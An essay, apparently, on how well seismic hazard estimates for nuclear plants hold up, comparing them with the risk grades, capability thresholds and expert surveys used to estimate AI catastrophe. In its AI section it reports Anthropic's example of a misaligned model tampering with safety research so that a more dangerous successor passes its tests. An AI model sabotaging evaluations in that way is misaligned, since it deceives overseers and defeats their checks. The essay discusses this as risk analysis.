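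The refinement project also found that recordings made since 2004 had already exceeded the upper limits on shaking that the PEGASOS experts had set. This mattered little in practice, because the newer limits did not significantly affect the hazard down to a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year. But it is a warning about the proposed remedy for Yucca Mountain, because experts can set a physical limit too low if they base it on a short record.

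### One model for the central and eastern United States

After 1989 the NRC had to deal with two rival seismic hazard estimates for the same American plants. In 2012 a single model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States replaced the two older source models. The NRC, DOE and the plant operators, represented by EPRI, jointly sponsored the new model.

EPRI had already used a simpler arrangement in 2004, when it sponsored the first study explicitly conducted at Level 3, on ground motion in the same region. A single technical integrator built the model in about a year, using a panel of specialists as a "sounding board". The specialists presented their own models and kept arguing for their own positions, but took no responsibility for the result. The NRC concluded that a larger team should evaluate the models and that all its members should take responsibility for the final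 model. Later Level 3 studies, including the one for the regional source model, used such teams.

The sponsors of the regional model shared the cost and received a common starting point for later studies. The NRC expected them all to accept the result as their own, which would prevent another split like the one between EPRI and Livermore. The sponsors also planned a matching ground-motion model with similar funding. Each plant's study still had to account for the local soil and rock, but it no longer needed a new map of earthquake sources for half the country.

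This arrangement has two disadvantages. The NRC helped pay for a model that it then endorsed for use by the plants it regulates. Relying on a single study also removes a useful check, since the NRC and DOE found the flaw in Livermore's questions about *a* and *b* because Livermore's results differed from EPRI's. If everyone uses the same model, an error in it may go unnoticed for longer. An independent review panel can partly compensate, but it doesn't produce a second hazard estimate for comparison.

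Plant owners soon had to use the new model. In March 2012, a year after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the NRC required every operating American plant to reassess its earthquake hazard. *Insights into Differences Between the Requirements* (Kammerer, 2017) summarises the steps. Each owner first compared a new estimate of the shaking with the level the plant's designers had assumed. Plants that did not pass this screening needed a further evaluation, usually a seismic probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely earthquakes are to cause a serious accident at the plant. The NRC would then decide whether to require changes.

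Kammerer, who helped prepare the NRC's 2012 guidelines, also describes some confusion among owners about which requirements applied, since the screening and the full risk assessment need different information about the hazard. Regional models added to the confusion, as did an engineering standard that had not kept up with changes in hazard analysis.

### Public and private owners at Hanford

The regional model did not cover the western United States, so the NRC told the plants there to do their own Level 3 studies. One of those plants, the Columbia Generating Station, is on DOE's Hanford Site in Washington State, which covers about 1,500 square kilometres and has many other nuclear facilities. DOE had already decided to replace its 1996 hazard study of the site because newer data and models might change the result. Energy Northwest, the utility that owns the Columbia plant, agreed to co-sponsor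 the new study.

DOE wanted the results to check existing facilities and design new ones, while its co-sponsor, Energy Northwest, needed them for a report due to the NRC by March 2015. DOE had planned the study before Energy Northwest joined, so the project's managers revised the work plan to meet the NRC's rules and leave enough time for extra calculations at the Columbia plant.

*An Application of the SSHAC Level 3 Process* (Coppersmith, Bommer and colleagues, 2013) describes how the sponsors shared one model of earthquake sources and one model of ground motion. Analysts used these models to calculate the hazard at the top of a layer of basalt beneath the sites that DOE and Energy Northwest had selected. Engineers could then calculate separately for each facility how the shallower rock and soil would change the shaking.

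The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory managed the project, and the sponsors, DOE and Energy Northwest, owned the reports and other products. But only the technical integration teams and their leaders had "intellectual ownership" of the scientific judgements. Under the project's rules, neither sponsor had the right to change the weight given to a fault model. This mattered because earth scientists were still debating whether the folded ridges around the site could produce earthquakes.

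These were the rules at the planning stage, as described by people involved in the project, including one employee of each sponsor. Their account is not independent evidence that the sponsors never influenced the teams. The sponsors also kept some indirect control because they chose the sites and paid for the work, and Energy Northwest's deadline affected the schedule. A shortage of time or money could limit the data the teams collected, even if nobody interfered with their weights.

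## Have the hazard estimates proved accurate and stable?

Someone who calls a hazard study a success may mean that the team followed the process, that the regulator accepted the result, that later studies agree with it, or that it matches actual ground shaking. The first two claims are much easier to support than the last.

Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the coast of central California, provides some evidence on all four. Its owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), completed a Level 3 study with a peer review panel in 2015, after the NRC asked plants to reassess their earthquake hazard. According to PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Updated Seismic Assessment* (2024), the NRC decided in December 2016 that the new hazard estimate was suitable for further safety assessments. PG&E used the estimate to update the plant's risk assessment, and in January 2019 the NRC required no further action.

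This is good evidence that PG&E used a recognised procedure and satisfied its regulator, but weak evidence that its hazard estimate is accurate. The panel and the NRC could not test the estimate, only judge the data and reasoning behind it.

### Boulders as a record of old shaking

Some boulders stand so precariously that a strong earthquake would topple them. If such a boulder has stood for 20,000 years, very strong shaking has probably been rare there. The undamaged rock layers at Yucca Mountain supported a similar inference. *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea at Double Rock, a coastal site near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The Hosgri fault, about 6 km offshore, is the main source of earthquake hazard at both Double Rock and the plant.

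The researchers needed to know how easily each boulder would fall and how long it had stood in its present shape. They photographed seven boulders from all sides, built three-dimensional models, and located each one's centre of mass and the points on which it would rock. They then calculated the chance of toppling for shaking of a given strength and character, using a formula that earlier researchers had checked on shaking tables. The most fragile boulder had a 50% chance of falling at a peak acceleration of 0.45 g.

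The researchers dated the boulders by measuring beryllium-10, an isotope that cosmic rays produce in exposed rock. The boulders took their present shape as neighbouring blocks fell away, and each fall exposed a fresh surface where beryllium-10 began to build up. The 31 samples gave ages from about 17,000 to 95,000 years. The youngest cluster, of six samples, averaged 21,000 years, give or take 2,400, and the researchers took this as the time since all seven boulders had reached their present shape.

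Combining a hazard curve with the chance of toppling at each level of shaking gives the rate at which the boulder should fall. Rood and colleagues rejected any curve that gave the most fragile boulder less than a 5% chance of surviving for 21,000 years. Under the usual Poisson assumption, this rules out curves that imply a fall more often than about once in 7,000 years. They set the weights of the rejected branches to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1.

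The table shows the effect on the peak acceleration with an annual frequency of exceedance of 1 in 10,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean curve | 1.02 g | 0.74 g |
| 5th percentile | 0.47 g | 0.44 g |
| 95th percentile | 1.51 g | 0.97 g |

The mean hazard estimate fell by 27%, and the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles fell by 49%. The original estimate came from the 2015 Diablo Canyon model, recalculated for Double Rock with a newer ground-motion component, so it is closely related to the SSHAC study's estimate but not identical. The new mean lies well inside the original range. If the boulders are a reliable guide, the original distribution was too high and too wide, but it did include the correct value.

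Rood and colleagues also estimated, more roughly, that the most fragile boulder was inconsistent with 93% of the weight in the model. This estimate assumes that the hazard curves never cross. If that were true and only the lowest 7% remained, the new 95th percentile would be around 0.5 g, not 0.97 g. Either the curves cross a good deal or the two calculations differ in some other way, so the 93% is not a reliable measure of how much of the model the boulder rules out.

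### Dropping a branch or reducing its weight

A cutoff at 5% treats a branch that gives the boulder a 6% chance of survival the same as one that gives it a 90% chance. The alternative is Bayesian updating, in which the analyst multiplies each branch's weight by the chance of survival it implies, then rescales. The two methods can give quite different answers, as an invented tree with three branches shows:

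| Branch | Old weight | Boulder should fall once in | Chance of surviving 21,000 years | New weight with 5% cutoff | New weight with Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard | 0.4 | 100,000 years | 81% | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Middle hazard | 0.5 | 10,000 years | 12% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| High hazard | 0.1 | 2,000 years | 0.003% | 0 | close to 0 |

Both methods dispose of the high branch. Only Bayesian updating moves most of the weight to the low one.

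In 2020 Rood and colleagues decided against Bayesian updating because it can give the same fault model different weights depending on which ground-motion formula it is paired with. This is awkward when separate teams have built the fault and ground-motion parts of the logic tree. The researchers advised experts to find out which assumptions had produced the rejected hazard curves, and to consider adding new models if none of the existing ones was adequate.

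In a later study, three of them used the Bayesian method to test a hazard model for the southern San Andreas fault against the joint survival of five boulders (Rood, Stafford and Rood, 2024). The estimated mean shaking at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year fell by 65%, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile narrowed by 72%. The boulders stand at Lovejoy Buttes, 15 km from the fault (Cano Bordajandi, *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA*). In the same article, the lead researcher, Anna Rood, said that such a large inconsistency raises important questions about how well scientists understand earthquake processes. The researchers concluded that both the earthquake sources and the ground-motion formulas in the model needed to be re-examined.

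### How far to trust the boulders

A standing boulder sets an upper limit on past shaking, so the method can show that a hazard estimate is too high but not that it is too low.

Survivorship bias is another problem, because the researchers based their result on the most fragile boulder still standing and could not measure those that had fallen. Suppose a site once had twenty equally fragile boulders, each with a 5% chance of survival. If they fell independently, the chance that at least one survived would be 64%. The same earthquakes shake all the boulders at a site, so the real figure would be lower, and six other boulders at Double Rock are also still standing. But the 5% cutoff is less strict than it looks if the researchers chose the boulder because it survived.

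The result also depends on estimating the boulder's fragility correctly. An older method gave a single toppling threshold of 0.23 g for the most fragile boulder, about half the newer median. Using that threshold could have led the researchers to reject sound hazard curves. When they varied the fragility and the age within their margins of error, the mean fell by between 8% and 51%, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

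Imperial College London's *Earthquake forecasting clues unearthed in strange precariously balanced rocks* acknowledges that PG&E helped to fund the Double Rock study. Several of the researchers worked for the company, which had an obvious interest in a lower hazard estimate. Even so, PG&E's 2024 update changed only the inputs for two faults and did not use the boulders to lower the estimate.

### Tests against recorded shaking

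Instruments measure shaking directly, but their records are short, so a test at a single site has low statistical power (the chance of detecting an error of a given size). If the estimated frequency of exceeding some level of shaking is 1 in 10,000 a year but the true frequency is 1 in 1,000, fifty years of records have only about a 5% chance of including even one exceedance.

Analysts can increase statistical power by pooling many sites. Mak and Schorlemmer (2016), in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard*, tested four editions of the U.S. Geological Survey's national hazard maps against shaking since 2000. For California, they used 690 stations that had recorded 1,775 earthquakes. For the central and eastern states, which had almost no suitable instruments, they estimated ground motion from the public's online reports of felt shaking.

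They counted the sites where shaking had exceeded a given level and checked whether the count fell within the forecast's 5th to 95th percentiles. It generally did in both regions, although the maps seemed to overestimate slow shaking in California. In the central and eastern states, earthquakes caused by injecting fluid underground raised the observed hazard, but not enough to invalidate the maps as a whole.

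The stations had about ten years of records each, for a total of roughly 6,900 station-years. If each station had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exceeding a given level of shaking, about 0.7 exceedances would be expected in total. If the stations were independent, three or more exceedances would be grounds for rejecting the forecast at the 5% level. The test would have about a 97% chance of detecting a tenfold underestimate of the frequency, but only a 16% chance of detecting a twofold one. The real chances are lower because one large earthquake shakes many stations at once.

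When results are pooled across sites, an overestimate at one can hide an underestimate at another. Agreement across California is some reassurance about the general method of PSHA, but it is much weaker evidence about the estimate for a particular plant, especially at the low frequencies that matter most for nuclear safety.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Evaluation of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) for Nuclear Installations*, published in 2024, supports a recommendation that analysts compare both their assumptions and their overall results with observations. They can use the comparison to decide whether a logic-tree branch is adequate or how much weight it deserves. The agency also tells them to allow for the fact that the observational records are shorter than the return periods used in design.

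### What a single earthquake can show

In November 2019 an earthquake of about magnitude 4.9 damaged the French town of Le Teil. The 2020 European hazard model (ESHM20), published after the earthquake, gives the town a peak acceleration on rock of 0.04 g for a return period of 475 years. *Can Damage Observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) Earthquake Challenge ESHM20* (Trevlopoulos, Gehl and Negulescu, 2024) cites a separate simulation that estimated shaking of 0.3 to 1.9 g near the fault.

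One town exceeding 0.04 g does not by itself show that the hazard value was wrong. Its return period is 475 years, so among hundreds of towns, one should exceed its own 475-year value every year or so. The estimate that shaking in the town reached 0.3 to 1.9 g is a more serious challenge to the hazard value, though nobody recorded the shaking there. The nearest instrument, 15 km from the epicentre, measured 0.045 g.

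Trevlopoulos and colleagues compared parts of the European hazard and risk models with inspection reports on 327 buildings after an earthquake. Some results diverged, which they attributed to factors outside the models, such as uncertainty about the earthquake's location. Published estimates of its depth ranged from 1 to 11.5 km, a large difference for a town almost directly above it. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also shows that it is hard to refute a model with one earthquake.

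In August 2011, an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant more strongly than its designers had assumed, which showed that the design level was not an upper limit. The designers had chosen that level more than two decades before the SSHAC guidelines appeared, and the SSHAC model of earthquake sources for the region came out only in 2012. There was no SSHAC prediction for the site beforehand, so the earthquake cannot be used to judge whether a SSHAC study would have been accurate.

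Across many plants, shaking will sometimes exceed even a well-estimated design level. If sixty plants each ran for forty years, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per plant per year of shaking above the design level, the chance of at least one exceedance would be about 21%. A fair test would need hazard curves that analysts had finished before the earthquake, and would have to count every plant, including those that did not shake.

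### Diablo Canyon after 2015

Later studies provide evidence that the estimates are stable, though not necessarily that they are accurate. In 2022 California passed a law to keep Diablo Canyon running and required PG&E to update its seismic assessment. The law set no technical criteria, and PG&E chose to follow the main features of a Level 1 study. The work took from June 2023 to January 2024.

The team started from the 2015 model and looked for new information that might change it. The most important was new dating of a sea-floor feature that the Hosgri fault has displaced. This made the estimate of the fault's slip rate there more reliable, and the team raised the fault's average slip rate from 1.70 to 2.14 mm a year (26%). It lowered the rate for the smaller Los Osos fault by 9–15% and did not change the ground-motion model.

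PG&E scaled the 2015 hazard curves instead of recalculating the hazard in full. The shaking at a given annual frequency rose by 5–7% for the slowest vibrations and 3–4% for faster ones. These changes are small partly because hazard curves are steep. If doubling the strength of shaking makes it ten times rarer, a 20% increase in the estimated frequency of every level of shaking raises the shaking at a fixed frequency by less than 6%. An estimate can therefore look more stable when measured by shaking than by frequency.

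The agreement between 2015 and 2024 is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because the participants had worked on the 2015 studies and asked whether that model needed changing rather than what model they would build from scratch. Albert Kottke, a PG&E employee, was both a project sponsor and the project technical integrator, who coordinated the work on earthquake sources and ground motion. Two peer reviewers followed the study and another group from the University of California reviewed its process, which helps but does not make the update an independent repeat.

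### The dispute over the slip rate

California has its own Independent Peer Review Panel for the plant, made up of specialists from state and county agencies. In its first report on the update, in August 2024, the panel asked for more documentation and a new ranking of the inputs that most affect the hazard. PG&E replied in January 2025, but the panel was still not satisfied a year later.

The Independent Peer Review Panel (2026) argues that the best estimate of the Hosgri slip rate is 2.6 mm a year, based on the newly dated feature. The panel thinks PG&E gave too much weight to older sites where the displaced features are poorly defined or their ages are speculative. It also objects that PG&E widened the published range for the displacement by 10 m at each end without explaining why.

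A 2016 study for the NRC found that the fault may have sped up, from 0.21 mm a year over the past 2.6 million years to 2.17 mm a year over the past 20,000. If it has, long-term averages understate the present hazard. PG&E replied that a long-term average includes more earthquakes and smooths out temporary variations. It had left the 2016 study out of the model because of the study's simplifying assumptions. The panel answered that all the models have such assumptions, and that PG&E had to evaluate the study properly before excluding it.

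By PG&E's own account, using 2.6 mm a year would raise the design-related shaking 6% above the 2015 value, instead of 3%. That difference is small compared with the range of uncertainty in the 2015 model. The complaint about documentation matters more, because the SSHAC process depends on a team giving a technical reason for each interpretation it rejects.

Peter Bird, an emeritus professor at UCLA and a consultant to groups including San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, raises a more fundamental challenge. In *Correcting 4 False Assumptions in PG&E's Seismic Source Characterization*, Bird (2024) argues that PG&E seriously underestimated the hazard, and that one of its errors was to treat the Irish Hills, next to the plant, as a rigid block that rises without deforming inside. According to the NRC's summary of the petition that Bird supported, critics say that PG&E neglected thrust faults (on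 which one side rides up over the other) beneath the plant and the hills.

PG&E reviewed the group's public testimony for its update and concluded that the 2015 team had already considered some of the proposals, and that others conflicted with the evidence or were technically wrong. The boulders at Double Rock are also evidence against a much higher hazard, since nearby thrust earthquakes would have shaken them too. This evidence is not conclusive, because the boulders are not at the plant, and shaking from a thrust fault can be especially strong directly above it.

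### When should a study be updated?

Engineers need hazard estimates that don't change with every new paper but are updated often enough to stay current. Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 guidelines, the sponsor first evaluates whether the existing study is still adequate. If it is, the sponsor can keep it. If not, the sponsor can replace it by starting again, revise it by changing parts of the model, or refine it by adding detail to a model that is basically sound. The agency also states that the new guidelines do not invalidate studies done under the old ones.

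PG&E's update is an example of such an evaluation. The team asked whether new information would change the hazard significantly, whether any new input lay outside the center, body and range of the 2015 model, and whether the evaluators still had confidence in their assessment. The team found that the slip rates mattered, so it changed them and kept the rest of the model.

DOE requires a seismic hazard review at least every ten years for many of its nuclear facilities. *Development and Application of the Seismic Hazard Periodic Reevaluation Methodology* (Kammerer, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for these reviews that Idaho National Laboratory tried on two of its facilities, a fuel-making plant and a research reactor. Analysts first do a quick Level 1 or 2 study, then work through seven questions.

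| Question | Answer in Idaho |
|---|---|
| Are there significant new data, models or methods? | Yes |
| Would they lead to a new hazard model? | Yes |
| Has the technical basis of the old model changed? | Yes, it was no longer viable |
| Has the estimated hazard changed? | Up in some cases, down in others |
| Does the design still cover the mean hazard at the required frequency? | Yes, after a check of two small exceedances |
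| Does it cover the shaking used to design a new facility? | Yes |
| Does the facility's own risk meet the safety criteria? | No need to ask |

The laboratory therefore did not have to update its hazard study. The existing study remains the official baseline for the next ten-year review, even though its technical basis had failed. Analysts may not use the quick study for design or safety assessments.

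This is a sensible way to decide whether a building needs attention, because an expensive new study of a structure that is strong enough anyway would be of little use. But it means that a hazard study can stay in force for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, so an unchanged official estimate does not show that the science has held up.

### Would a different team get the same answer?

Agreement between separate teams would be the most direct evidence that good procedure removes disagreement. Livermore and EPRI studied the same sites, but they did so before the process existed. The two volcanic studies at Yucca Mountain agreed closely, but most of the second panel had served on the first. The Swiss refinement project and the Diablo Canyon update both began with an existing model, so neither was fully independent of earlier work.

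Trevlopoulos and colleagues mention a 2013 exercise, led by Julian Bommer, in which three independent teams implemented the same ground-motion models and compared their results. Such a comparison can expose programming errors and ambiguous instructions, and it is worth doing because contractors in the Swiss project got different results from the same inputs. But because the teams used the same models, the exercise could not show whether they would have chosen and weighted models alike.

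Having two teams separately estimate the hazard at the same site would be a better test, especially where both estimates could later be checked against a group of boulders or some other geological record.

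## What catastrophe estimates do AI developers publish?

Unlike teams that study the same nuclear site, AI developers do not estimate a common quantity. They publish verbal risk grades and capability thresholds, and their leaders occasionally give percentages in interviews, often for different events. Surveys of outside experts supply more numbers, but their organisers also define catastrophe differently.

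### Anthropic's graded words

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates catastrophic risk in words such as "very low" and "low". Under its current safety policy, it reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, as the blogger Zvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The first of these reports was its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

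In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

In the April update, Anthropic defined the rated event as one that makes later major harm more likely, rather than as the catastrophe itself. For example, a model might tamper with the results of safety research so that a more dangerous successor passes its tests. The rating covers only Anthropic's own models.

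Anthropic's August report contains something like a risk model. It lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm. Anthropic considers how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would catch it. For kinds of misalignment Anthropic has already seen, the likelihood is high, but the company rates both the expected harm and the chance that safeguards fail as low.

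Words like these have no standard numerical value, so a reader cannot calculate the combined probability. If "high" means 90% and the two "low" ratings each mean 10%, the product is 0.9%. If "low" means 1% instead, the product is 0.009%, a hundred times smaller. Both readings are reasonable, and two developers who used the same words could unknowingly differ by at least this much.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed some of Anthropic's arguments. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", although it found several supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without an incident are little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters, just as fifty years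 without strong shaking at a nuclear site are little help in estimating the risk of a rare earthquake.

METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's February rating of "very low" risk from automated research and development, in which AI systems take over scientific and technical work. It objected to the rigour of Anthropic's argument and concluded that the rating was not adequately supported. This criticism does not show that the risk was higher than Anthropic claimed.

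In August, Anthropic's rating for automated research was "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes this rating as unchanged, but METR's account of the February report implies that it had risen. The commentary also notes that models now score too well on Anthropic's best tests of this ability for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic also disclosed that the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests had had a gap for eleven months, and it then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A developer may therefore change its stated risk because it has found a mistake, even if its models have not changed.

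Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing much that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Such disclosure makes companies harder to compare, because a developer that publishes less may look safer.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety frameworks on what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

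A capability threshold marks what a model can do, which does not by itself determine the probability of disaster. Two models that could both help an amateur attack a power grid would carry very different risks if one were available to anyone and the other only to a few vetted customers. To work out the risk from a capability level, someone would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often safeguards would stop them, and how much damage the rest would do.

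### Percentages from company leaders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10–20%, usually without giving a time frame. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, declined to give a number in 2025 but thought the risk was above zero and probably not negligible.

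Amodei's 25% is compatible with the "very low" rating his company, Anthropic, gave a few months later, because the two describe different risks. Amodei was talking about the future of AI in general, including systems that nobody has built yet, and he did not define how bad an outcome would have to be to count. Anthropic was rating the danger from specific models it already had. Even if "very low" were converted into a number, averaging it with 25% would not produce an estimate of any identifiable risk.

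A percentage given in an interview also comes without the reasoning behind it. Amodei's 25%, for example, isn't broken down into the risks from misaligned models, from people misusing AI, and from governments or companies gaining too much power, so readers can't check which part another developer would dispute.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Researchers outside the companies have asked more precise questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed every round.

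The researchers divided AI risk into 24 types. Each expert rated only the types they knew about, so each type had between 34 and 163 raters. For each type, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

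The experts made these estimates for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations do only what they already do. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also take cost-effective precautions. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for four types of risk.

| Type of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
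| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the mean estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 types. These percentages cannot be added because one disaster could belong to several types. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

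The definition of catastrophic harm also sets a much lower threshold for financial damage than for deaths. If a life is worth $10 million, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack that causes almost no deaths could give the same answer as one who expects a pandemic. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

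The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The study reports their mean distribution, which in effect weights each rater of a risk equally, and sets no test for consensus on severity. As with hazard curves, a few high values can raise the mean well above most answers. If five experts answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%, the mean is about 20%, while the median is 2%. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, would not show such a split either, because it measures how precisely the sample estimates the mean rather than how much the experts disagree.

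The researchers published the study's data and quoted the experts' reasons anonymously. Other analysts can therefore calculate medians or try different weights, but they cannot correct for who took part. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. The experts also rated their own specialities, which may particularly worry them, and they have no record as forecasters.

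### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The panel included AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. For one question, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

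The institute also asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by its end. The forecasters considered two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

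| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are like two unweighted branches of a logic tree. If they were the only possible scenarios, a forecaster who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate 3.6% overall by 2100, and one who gave it a 60% chance would estimate 6.8%. The two forecasters might agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and disagree only about how soon it will arrive.

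Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become catastrophic. Some expected smaller incidents to lead to protective laws first. To reflect such disagreement, the institute reports separate medians for each group and summarises the forecasters' reasons. A median alone hides how many people gave extreme answers.

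The same institute had tried to reduce disagreement in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. At the end, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

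It is unclear which group to believe. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a few years. Some participants doubted that all of them deserved the title, and complained of careless answers. The effective altruism movement takes extinction risk unusually seriously, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

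Both groups may also have anchored on earlier numbers. The background material on AI listed seven previous estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers changed how they asked the question. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but this is still a reason not to read much into small differences between their answers.

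### Estimating a risk one step at a time

Another approach is to ask experts about the steps that lead to a disaster, then combine their answers mathematically. In 2025 Malcolm Murray and others at SaferAI, a non-profit, tried part of this in a pilot study. They gave experts results from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models, and asked them to estimate the probabilities of success in a cyberattack. A developer's test result could then serve as evidence about a particular step.

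Suppose, for example, that two developers estimate the yearly chance that someone uses their model to black out a large city:

| Step | Developer 1 | Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts it | 20% | 20% |
| The model's safeguards fail to stop the group | 10% | 50% |
| The attack gets into the grid's controls | 10% | 10% |
| The blackout lasts long enough to kill many people | 5% | 5% |
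| All four | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The final estimates differ by a factor of five, entirely because of the safeguards. The developers could investigate this difference by having outsiders attack both systems. If they had published only the final estimates, they might have argued about electricity grids instead of safeguards.

The method can only include routes to disaster that someone has thought of, and multiplying several small numbers can make a badly understood danger look negligible. Estimators must also give each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A group clever enough to get past the safeguards is probably better than average at breaking into a grid, so treating the steps as independent would understate the risk.

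### Which figures concern the same event?

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | One of its models makes later major harm more likely | No fixed date | "Low" |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Musk | AI annihilates humanity | Usually none given | 10–20% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
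| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | By 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years | By 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on progress |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | By 2100 | 2.1% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
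| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | By 2100 | 0.38% |

Only two pairs of rows cover the same event over the same period. The two extinction estimates from 2022 can be compared directly. The estimates for the death of more than 10% of people come from different groups four years apart, and only the 2026 estimates assume a particular rate of progress.

Estimates for different events can still constrain one another. If AI annihilated humanity within five years, more than 10% of people would also have died, so the smaller catastrophe must be at least as probable as annihilation. Anyone who gives 20% for annihilation this century is therefore at least twice as pessimistic as the median expert on the institute's panel, even when that expert assumes rapid progress, and different definitions cannot explain the gap.

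The Delphi study and the institute's question about smaller events share a financial threshold of $100 billion. Experts on the institute's panel gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance of an event by 2050 gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, despite a death threshold twenty thousand times higher. But they could also count damage to democracy and losses that built up gradually. Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers summarised the answers, since the Delphi figure is a mean and the institute's is a median.

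### The case against a single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that some of the disagreement may come from asking for probabilities at all. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that a probability works well for randomness but hides how little someone knows. Most uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from this lack of knowledge.

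Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At least two sides are blank, so a star is possible to a degree of at most 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between the two reflects ignorance about the three hidden sides. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides resembled the visible ones would give a single probability of 1/3.

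For AI risk, Lohn would have each expert divide a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. Two very different states of knowledge can then give the same 25%:

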